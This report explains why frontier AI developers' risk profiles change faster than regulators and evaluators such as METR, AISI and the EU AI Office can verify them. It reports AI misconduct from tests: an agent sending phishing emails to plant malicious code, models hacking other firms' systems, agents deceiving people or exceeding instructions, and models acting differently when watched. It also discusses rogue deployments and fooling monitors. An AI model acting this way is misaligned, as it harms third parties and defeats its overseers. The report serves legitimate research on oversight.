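# Why AI Capabilities Change Faster Than Regulators Can Verify Their Risks

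## What regulators try to verify, and why timing matters

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, are companies that build AI models at or near the highest current capability. Governments have begun to regulate these companies, so they need to know what the models could do and whether the companies' precautions would work. Finding out takes time, and the companies keep changing their models in the meantime.

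Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is an example. METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from frontier models, published its review of the report's section on automated research and development on 8 May, according to METR's *Featured Research*. *AI Round-Up* (Wright, 2026) reports that in the last week of July the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, was already testing a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5. A regulator reading the February report that week would have had a carefully reviewed account of the company from before it built that model.

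### What a risk profile consists of

A developer's risk profile is the harms its systems could cause and how likely those harms are. It depends on the models' capabilities (what they can do when someone competent prompts them and gives them tools) and their tendencies (what they are inclined to do without being asked). It also depends on the safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and security, and on who has access to the models and how they use them. Any of these factors can change while the others stay the same. For example, a company that opens an old model to a million new users changes its risk profile without retraining the model.

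METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sorts much the same material into means, motive and opportunity. "Means" covers the harmful actions an AI agent could take, "motive" whether it might attempt them, and "opportunity" whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards. METR applied these categories to agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model within the company, often before its public release.

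Internal deployment is one reason why a whole company has a risk profile, as well as each of its models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance, and that a model can do harm without reaching a customer. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole organisation. Their list of risks also includes the theft of a model or of user data, which depends on the company's security and very little on how the model answers questions. Two companies could run identical models and have quite different risk profiles if only one of them monitored its agents.

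### Evaluation, audit and verification

People use these three words loosely, and they name different activities.

An evaluation tests a model's capabilities, tendencies or safeguards. For example, Wright reports that in AISI's cyber tests of 25 to 28 July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, the agent invented identities and sent phishing emails to get malicious code into a real open-source project. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, but AISI had switched off the filters that detect and block cyber activity, so those actions are evidence about the model but provide little evidence about the product that OpenAI's customers use. The two models' totals can be compared as rates only if both had the same number of runs.

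An audit is an independent examination of a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. METR's review of Anthropic's February report comes close, since outsiders examined the company's written claims. The standard is the weak point because, as Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), nobody has settled what a rigorous AI audit involves.

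Verification means using independent evidence to establish whether a developer's claim about risk is true. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models, and proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies to confirm that it had. These evaluators would only need to determine whether the slowdown had happened, not whether it was wise.

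Evaluating a model is different from verifying a developer's claims about it. A developer can evaluate its own models without anyone verifying the results, and an outside evaluator may examine a question on which the developer made no claim. Brundage and colleagues want frontier AI auditors both to check claims and to evaluate systems and practices, with deep access to non-public information. They also warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading "within days or weeks".

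The verification lag is the age of the newest verified evidence. Suppose an outside team checks a developer every six months and each check takes two months. The team's evidence is two months old when it publishes and eight months old just before it publishes again. The longest lag is therefore the interval between checks plus the time one check takes.

Two more terms follow from this. Reported risk is the level of risk a developer states to regulators or the public, and actual risk is the level its systems pose now, whether or not anyone has measured it. The reporting gap is actual risk now minus the risk last reported. Write A(t) for actual risk today, and A(s) and R(s) for actual and reported risk on the earlier date s when the developer reported. Then:

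A(t) − R(s) = [A(t) − A(s)] + [A(s) − R(s)]

A(t) − A(s) is the change since the report, and A(s) − R(s) is the error in the report from the start, whether accidental or deliberate. No one can calculate these terms because there is no agreed unit of risk, but they help distinguish two complaints that are easy to confuse: that developers' reports are out of date, and that they were wrong when written.

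The actual risk can also be lower than companies' statements imply. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, has suggested that some in the industry may be warning of human extinction partly as marketing, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A company may also have tightened its safeguards since it last reported.

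### Who does what

Developers write most of the documents, including system cards and risk reports. A system card describes the developer's tests and safeguards for a particular model. A risk report covers the company's systems more broadly. Outside evaluators such as METR also test models, generally with access granted by the developers. Publicly funded government institutes such as AISI do similar work.

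The AI Office, part of the European Commission, regulates the most capable AI models in the European Union. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office can demand documents and, if these fall short, evaluate a model itself. It sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, within a month of gaining the power. On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Accounts differ on what those companies had to answer. Arab 48 describes questions about safety and security, whereas Mondaq links the companies to questions about training data and copyright, and describes separate safety requests to developers the Commission did not name.

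### Collingridge's dilemma and Marchant's pacing problem

The worry about timing is older than AI regulation. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described what he called the dilemma of control. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out the two conditions he began from: someone must know that a technology has or will have harmful effects, and it must still be possible to change the technology to avoid them. The two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, people can change a technology but do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", as quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018). Collingridge's example was the car, which people could easily have redesigned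 in 1908, when nobody could foresee air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol.

Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless and relied on correction instead. He called a decision corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and then undo it at little expense. The verification lag slows discovery, because unless an accident reveals a mistake sooner, a regulator learns of it when the results of the next check arrive.

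Croy objected that correction is expensive, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without forecasting how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge had ruled out. Croy argued that most technologies lie somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. The consequences of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to foresee than those of a car in 1908. Similarly, a new AI model usually resembles its predecessor, so old test results keep some of their value, though how much is an empirical question.

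*Social Control of Technological Risks* traces Collingridge's dilemma to a normal order of events, in which a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it and scale it up. Frontier AI departs from this picture because developers restart part of the sequence with each new model, and knowledge of the previous model arrives while the next is still new.

Gary Marchant, an American legal scholar, described a different mismatch, known as the pacing problem, in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011). He argued that technology is speeding up while legislatures, regulators and courts are, if anything, slowing down, which leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others without meaningful oversight. One of his examples was the American antitrust case against Microsoft, in which appeal judges had to rule on six-year-old conduct in a market that had since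 changed.

The EU's AI Act began as another example of the pacing problem. Tekla Emborg, in Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023), noted that the Commission's 2021 proposal contained no definition of general-purpose AI, and that legislators were still fighting over the omission at the end of 2023. Technology Liberation Front's *the pacing problem the collingridge dilemma technological determinism* (2018) treats Collingridge's dilemma as, in a sense, the pacing problem restated. The two overlap, but a legislature that acted overnight would solve only Marchant's pacing problem. It would still face Collingridge's dilemma because it would not know what to forbid.

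The difficulty with verifying frontier AI is narrower than either of these. A law can be up to date even when nobody can check in time whether companies comply with it. By August 2026 the EU had closed the gap that Emborg described, and the AI Office had powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Virkkunen argued that the Act could keep up because it covers a model's whole life cycle, and she may well be right about the rules. But etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September the Commission was still working on secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself. Amending the Act more often would not have sped up that work. The regulator lacked recent evidence about particular companies from its own tests.

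### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the work of more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems improve rapidly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

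Waiting does not guarantee good evidence either. The same experts describe an "evaluation gap" in which a model's performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in real use. They add that testing has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go undetected.

Their own work shows how quickly a sound judgment can need revising. Published in February 2026 and based on evidence published before December 2025, it concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control with no clear way to regain it. METR then examined agents at four companies between 16 February and 16 March, and concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, though not one robust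 enough to withstand serious countermeasures. The two findings are compatible, but METR's is much more worrying, and METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to grow substantially within months.

California responded to the evidence dilemma with SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach behind the law, in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies verify the companies' claims. This should produce more evidence than California had before, but whether it does so in time depends on how soon government bodies verify what companies disclose.

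### The argument in five steps

Put together, these pieces yield an argument that regulators face something worse than slow evidence:

1. The risk profiles of frontier developers change quickly.
2. Verifying a risk profile takes longer than it takes the profile to change.
3. Safety margins do not cover the difference.
4. In the meantime, regulators depend on the developers' own reports.
5. So regulators cannot know how far reported risk departs from actual risk.

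The speed of change and the length of a check are both measurable. Even if a model's risk profile changes faster than anyone can verify it, an earlier test result can still be good enough when the safety margin is wide. The safety margin is the distance between a measured capability and the level at which assessors would call it dangerous. If a model fell far short of that level in spring, and nothing since could have closed the gap, the spring result is still good enough in autumn. Much of the argument that verification comes too late therefore depends on margins being thin, which may be true of hacking but not of some other hazards.

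The conclusion is also limited to what regulators can know, and it would hold even if every developer's reports turned out to be accurate.

Events in 2026 mostly support the claim that regulators depend on developers. In May, after four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, the Commission still had no access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had voluntarily offered access to one of its own models. When models from both companies broke into other firms' systems during tests that summer, the Commission learned of it from the companies, its officials say in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Since August, the AI Office has been able to compel developers to answer its questions, but the answers are still the developers'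 own accounts. Even METR, which had unusually deep access, let each company withdraw from its exercise without public notice and redact information about itself.

AISI is the exception because it did not need Anthropic to tell it what Claude Mythos 5 did in July. AISI's own security team noticed the traffic leaving the network and contained the incident within about an hour. But AISI is a testing institute, not a regulator, and it directly observed how models behaved in its own tests, not how their developers were using them.

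## How fast a developer's risk profile changes

The argument that verification comes too late starts from the claim that frontier developers' risk profiles change quickly. METR, AISI and others have tracked capability long enough to estimate how fast it grows, but capability is only one part of a risk profile, and nobody can measure the whole.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR gives an AI agent a large set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled professionals on most of the same tasks. The agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has an even chance of completing. This length is a measure of the task's difficulty. The agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

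To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the agent's results. In simplified form, the chance p that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the horizon and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Real results are less smooth than the curve. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

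In March 2025, METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) revised the estimates in January 2026, using 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at about seven months (196 days), but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024.

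AISI uses the same method for hacking tasks, such as reverse engineering and attacks on websites, but with a stricter standard of 80% success. Its estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend implied, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether they mark a new, faster trend. An official who planned a testing schedule around the November estimate would have had to revise it within three months.

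| Tasks | Success rate | Estimate by | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | METR | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Software | 50% | METR | 2023 to 2025 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Software | 50% | METR | 2024 to 2025 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Software | 80% | AISI, from METR's data | since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| Hacking | 80% | AISI | up to November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
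| Hacking | 80% | AISI | late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

The last column is calculated from the doubling time, since a horizon that doubles every d days grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year. Small differences in doubling time therefore produce large differences in yearly growth. The 89-day estimate warrants the most caution, because METR published no margin of error for it and the same calculation gave 109 days before METR changed its tasks. METR also corrected a mistake in its method in March 2026. A doubling time of about four months is a safer estimate, since METR's 131 days and AISI's 4.2 months nearly agree.

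Doubling a model's time horizon takes more improvement at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that, for AI systems, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily. A model therefore needed much less improvement to get from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five or six minutes, and nine months later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour. Some of the rapid growth since 2024 probably came from passing through the range where difficulty barely increases, though by the same reasoning each doubling beyond 30 minutes reflects a larger improvement.

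METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons grow is more certain than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the human testers needed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

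### Newer figures, from autumn 2026

METR updated its measurements in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on work related to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

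Developers have also begun to publish figures on real work, which is less controlled than a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in March 2026 and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI says its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

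In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading. He points out that at 80% success, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. He has a good case about the level of the horizon. A 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of only a few hours on OpenAI's own work, whereas by May METR was warning that horizons had begun to exceed the range of its tests, which are unreliable above 16 hours. But the agents' success rate on these tasks rose from under a quarter to nearly half in seven months, which is fast enough to matter to anyone checking them once a year.

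The pace of change seems to have increased at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and staff interviews, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR guessed that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

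Two smaller estimates give reason to treat the doubling as provisional. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included models from every developer. OpenAI's internal measurements show frontier models gaining 16.4 points a year on a broad capability index since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 in the public version. The internal rate is about a sixth faster, though the two rates cover different periods and sets of models.

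Much of the evidence for Anthropic's acceleration comes from models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three such models, whose training finished between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, his account of METR's findings, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. A regulator who tracks public releases could therefore miss a change of pace until the newer models come out.

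### How often the leading model changes

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Between February 2024 and June 2026 the lead changed 17 times and lasted a median of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

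These changes often reflect one company overtaking another, so they do not show how fast any single developer moves. Release dates are a better measure. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 13 November 2025, GPT-5.2 on 11 December, GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026, GPT-5.4 on 5 March and GPT-5.5 on 23 April. The gaps range from four to eight weeks.

Many of these steps were small. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.3 Codex a score of 155.9 and GPT-5.4 a score of 156.2, each with a margin of error about ten points wide. An evaluator who skipped GPT-5.4 would probably have missed little. But the score rose by nearly nine points between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, so an evaluator who tested in November and returned in late April would have found a considerably stronger model.

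### What changes when the model stays the same

Release dates also miss a good deal, because a developer or its customers can get more out of a model they already have.

Better prompting and tools are one way a developer's risk profile can change. When METR moved its tests to different software, which changed the instructions and tools around each model, the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 on the same tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78. METR was only trying to reproduce its earlier results, so a company that sets out to improve its model's tools may achieve a larger change.

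More computing power per answer has a similar effect. To compare results over time, AISI normally limits a model to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per task. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. In its simulated attacks on company networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks that performance would keep improving beyond that. A customer with a larger budget can therefore use the same model to build a more dangerous system than the one AISI measured.

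This is a problem for laws that use the computing power spent on training to decide which models to regulate. Leicht argues in *A Moving Target* that the EU AI Act's threshold became a poor fit when developers started spending heavily on computing power to run models. The threshold still identifies expensive training runs, but it misses the capability users gain later by paying for more computing power.

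Developers also keep training models after evaluators have tested them. AISI tested one version of Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer one under the same name. The newer version was the first model to complete a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Internal deployment can grow even faster than capability. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of its researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16. Each additional agent is another chance for something to go wrong inside the company, and leaves the researcher less time to watch each one.

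Permissions and safeguards can change within hours. A company may let its agents spend money or edit important code without asking for approval. It may fix a faulty filter, or an outsider may find a way past one.

### Separating capability from risk

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded to METR's assessment by writing that the speed of AI progress "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase". He is probably right over several years, but capability and risk can change at different rates in the weeks or months between two checks.

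Suppose criminals ask a model for help with 100 cyberattacks and, with no filter in place, it helps them complete 10. Its successor could help them complete 40, but the developer has added a filter that blocks 90 of the 100 requests. If the filter blocks easy and hard requests alike, 4 attacks succeed. Capability has quadrupled while successful attacks have fallen by more than half. If someone then publishes a reliable way around the filter, the number could rise from 4 to 40 overnight without any change to the model.

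Risk can also rise while capability stays the same. Suppose a company runs a coding agent on computers with no outside connection, then gives it internet access to download software. The agent would score the same on any capability test, but it can now send emails, publish code and reach other organisations' systems. Claude Mythos 5 was able to send phishing emails during AISI's tests in July only because it could reach the internet.

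METR drew a similar distinction in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined the company's August 2026 report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. A regulator might have overestimated the immediate danger by looking only at the threshold, or missed how far the models had advanced by looking only at the overall judgment.

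### Models that keep learning

All of this assumes that a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds) stay fixed until the developer changes them. Conversations with users don't change an ordinary model's weights. Researchers are trying to build models that do learn from use, an ability called continual learning.

*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) considers how continual learning would affect regulation. Wilf-Townsend noted in December 2025 that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that kept learning from everyday use, although the coding company Cursor already updated one of its models several times a day.

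An audit before release can establish what a model can do on that date. But if a pharmaceutical company then uses the model in its research, the model might gradually get better at designing dangerous substances without anyone at the company wanting it to. Another customer might weaken the developer's safeguards, deliberately or by accident. Each customer's copy would develop differently, and Wilf-Townsend suggests there would eventually be at least as many models as users. Few people would then still be using the version that was audited.

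Testing more often would help only if auditors could decide which copies to test. Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring, which could reveal much of what individual users do. Regulators could instead examine the limits developers set on what a model may learn. This would be easier because there are far fewer developers than users, but it would work only if the limits held in practice. Continual learning would also complicate rules that focus on companies instead of models, since users would make some of the important changes after the developer had finished its work. Wilf-Townsend grants that the technology may never arrive or may prove harmless.

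### Does harm wait for adoption?

The strongest objection is that capabilities are growing quickly but risk need not grow with them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a new AI capability affects the world only after people build it into products and organisations change how they work to use those products. This takes years or decades, and is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, regulators have much longer to respond than the time horizons imply.

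The share of US firms using AI is growing more slowly than AI capabilities. The US Census Bureau's survey found that about 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. At that rate, the share would take more than two years to double, while METR's time horizons double in roughly four months. The survey does not measure how much each firm relies on AI, so use could be growing faster than the percentages suggest, but most firms were not using AI at all.

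But some harms can occur with very few users. Frontier developers deploy their models internally first, so an agent could damage a developer's systems or help someone steal a model before any other firm can adopt it. A single criminal group with access to a capable model can also attack firms that have never bought an AI product.

To protect against misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor want to rely mostly on defences outside the model, such as email filters and better network security, and they point out that defenders can use AI too. AISI's results do not rule out that such defences would work, since its simulated networks had no active defenders and AISI does not claim to know how the models would perform against well-protected systems. But if hospitals and small firms take years to adopt new technology, they may also take years to adopt these defences, and attackers could use AI against them in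 the meantime.

Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect more time to deal with harms that grow with ordinary use, such as job losses, medical errors or discriminatory decisions by insurers. It is much less reassuring about cyberattacks, help with weapons, the theft of models or agents escaping control inside a developer, which frontier safety laws such as California's SB 53 mainly address.

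## How long verification takes

The second step of the argument is that verifying a risk profile takes longer than the profile takes to change. Whether that is true depends on what the evaluator is checking. In 2025 and 2026, outside evaluators typically had between three working days and three weeks to test a new model before its release, less than the four to eight weeks between OpenAI's recent releases. METR took 13 weeks to examine the AI agents working inside four companies and publish its findings. The short tests fit within the release schedule only because they leave out most of a company's risk profile.

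### From access to a regulator's decision

Before outside evaluators can start a check, they and the developer have to agree on which models, documents and staff the evaluators may see, and what they may publish. METR's lawyers, Neal & Leroy, helped it structure its exercise with the four companies and negotiate the agreements. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Developers also have to trust the evaluator with their secrets. METR's *Updates* describe two security incidents from 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Hiring more evaluators would do little to speed up this stage, because they cannot start until the developer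 agrees, so a standing agreement or a legal right of access would help more.

The evaluator then adapts its tests or builds new ones. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch. It declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by the blogger miclchen. More money and staff can speed this step up a good deal, since several teams can build tests at once and start before the model exists.

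Next, the evaluator has to draw out the model's best performance, a step specialists call elicitation. A model that fails a test may lack the ability, but it may also have refused to try, run out of time or needed a better tool. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final version, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up its coding software. With more computing power, an evaluator can run many attempts at once, but it still cannot be sure when to stop, because another prompt or tool might produce a better result.

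Models may also behave differently for evaluators. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that frontier models answered more cautiously when they believed they were dealing with an AI company's staff. The effect was small on average but is getting harder to spot. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, while newer models do not. He added that the field does not really know how to solve the problem, so more money would not fix it soon.

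Analysis is slow for a similar reason. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute cleanly. Cotra, who works at METR, would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence than verify companies' current claims. Extra staff can speed up the reading of transcripts without making ambiguous results any clearer. According to Infobae, METR changed its view of what might slow Anthropic's progress several times during its 11 weeks at the company, and was still not confident in its conclusion at the end.

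The developer then usually reads the draft. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that they were checking only for confidential material, and it changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any that relied on non-public information. Anthropic had a similar veto over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it neither blocked publication nor redacted anything. It redacted much more of METR's November assessment, and METR found some of those redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they hid. An evaluator cannot speed up this stage by hiring more staff, but the developer could assign more people to it, or the two sides could agree in advance on what counts as confidential.

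Finally, a regulator has to read the results and decide what to do. About six weeks after making its first formal requests under the AI Act, the European Commission was still reviewing developers' replies. More officials would help, but companies would still need time to answer questions. If a regulator had taken six weeks to act on METR's findings about the four companies, the evidence behind its decision would have been 15 weeks old.

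Some of these stages overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the delay. A better measure is how old the newest evidence is when an evaluator publishes. In METR's work with developers in 2026, that evidence was between one and 16 weeks old.

| What METR examined | Newest evidence | Published | Age at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February | 12 March | 4 weeks |
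| AI agents inside four companies | 16 March | 19 May | 9 weeks |
| Anthropic's August report, section on automated research | 15 July | 5 November | 16 weeks |
| Pace of AI research at Anthropic | 29 October | 5 November | 1 week |

A review can take a month even when it mainly assesses the developer's own documents, as METR's (2026) review of the sabotage report did (first row). Those documents can also change during a review. METR (2026) wrote two versions of its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, the second to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make.

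The last two rows come from the same 11 weeks of work. METR's estimate of the pace of research drew on unreleased models, two of which finished training while METR was there, according to The Indian Express. But its verdict on risk concerned the models Anthropic had on 15 July, because METR was reviewing a report Anthropic published in August. An evaluator who reviews a developer's report starts with evidence as old as the report.

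### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Before METR's *Frontier Risk Report* on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, most outside checks concentrated on one model at the time of its release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that a company may have used a model internally for weeks or months before release. METR designed its report to assess whole companies because it wanted a check that it could repeat at intervals, regardless of what the companies were launching.

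During the assessment window, from 16 February to 16 March 2026, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, and told it how staff used and monitored AI agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its evidence on capabilities included six sets of standard tests and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. METR also drew on three weeks that one of its researchers had spent inside Anthropic, posing as a misbehaving AI to test whether the company's monitoring would detect it.

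METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which runs to more than 300 pages, and sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date. They could comment on the draft but had no right to approve it. The public report came out on 19 May, nine weeks after the window closed.

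METR found that the agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish or appear to finish. However, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The companies' monitoring varied in quality but caught many instances of harmful behaviour. The researcher at Anthropic disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, though monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR thought a small rogue deployment was plausible but concluded that agents could not hide a large one from a company that was actively investigating.

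The conditions attached to the exercise limit how much a regulator could rely on it. The companies could withdraw without public notice until they approved the disclosures. METR mentioned their redactions only where it judged them very important to its conclusions. METR depends on good relations with the companies and acknowledges that this affected its choices. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its findings and, to its credit, disclosed all this, but it says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

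Between March and May, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 (on 23 April) and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. These public releases probably make METR's evidence look more out of date than it was, because METR was examining internal models. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the announcement, so METR may have seen a version of it. But the companies' internal work had also advanced by May, and readers of the report could not tell how far.

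METR tentatively planned to run a similar exercise in late 2026, but by early November it had published no second assessment of all four companies. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists one later exercise, from August to October, which matches the dates of its work with only Anthropic. METR has since examined parts of the other companies. One of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. METR published the findings in October.

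The newest evidence covering all four companies together was almost eight months old by early November. If time horizons double every four months, they would have nearly quadrupled since the window closed. If METR finished a second window at the end of November and again took nine weeks to publish, its findings would appear in early February 2027, when the old evidence would be more than ten months old.

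### Tests before a release

Testing a single model before its release is much quicker. Miclchen used system cards and METR's reports to compile the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed.

| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks (accounts differ) |
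| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

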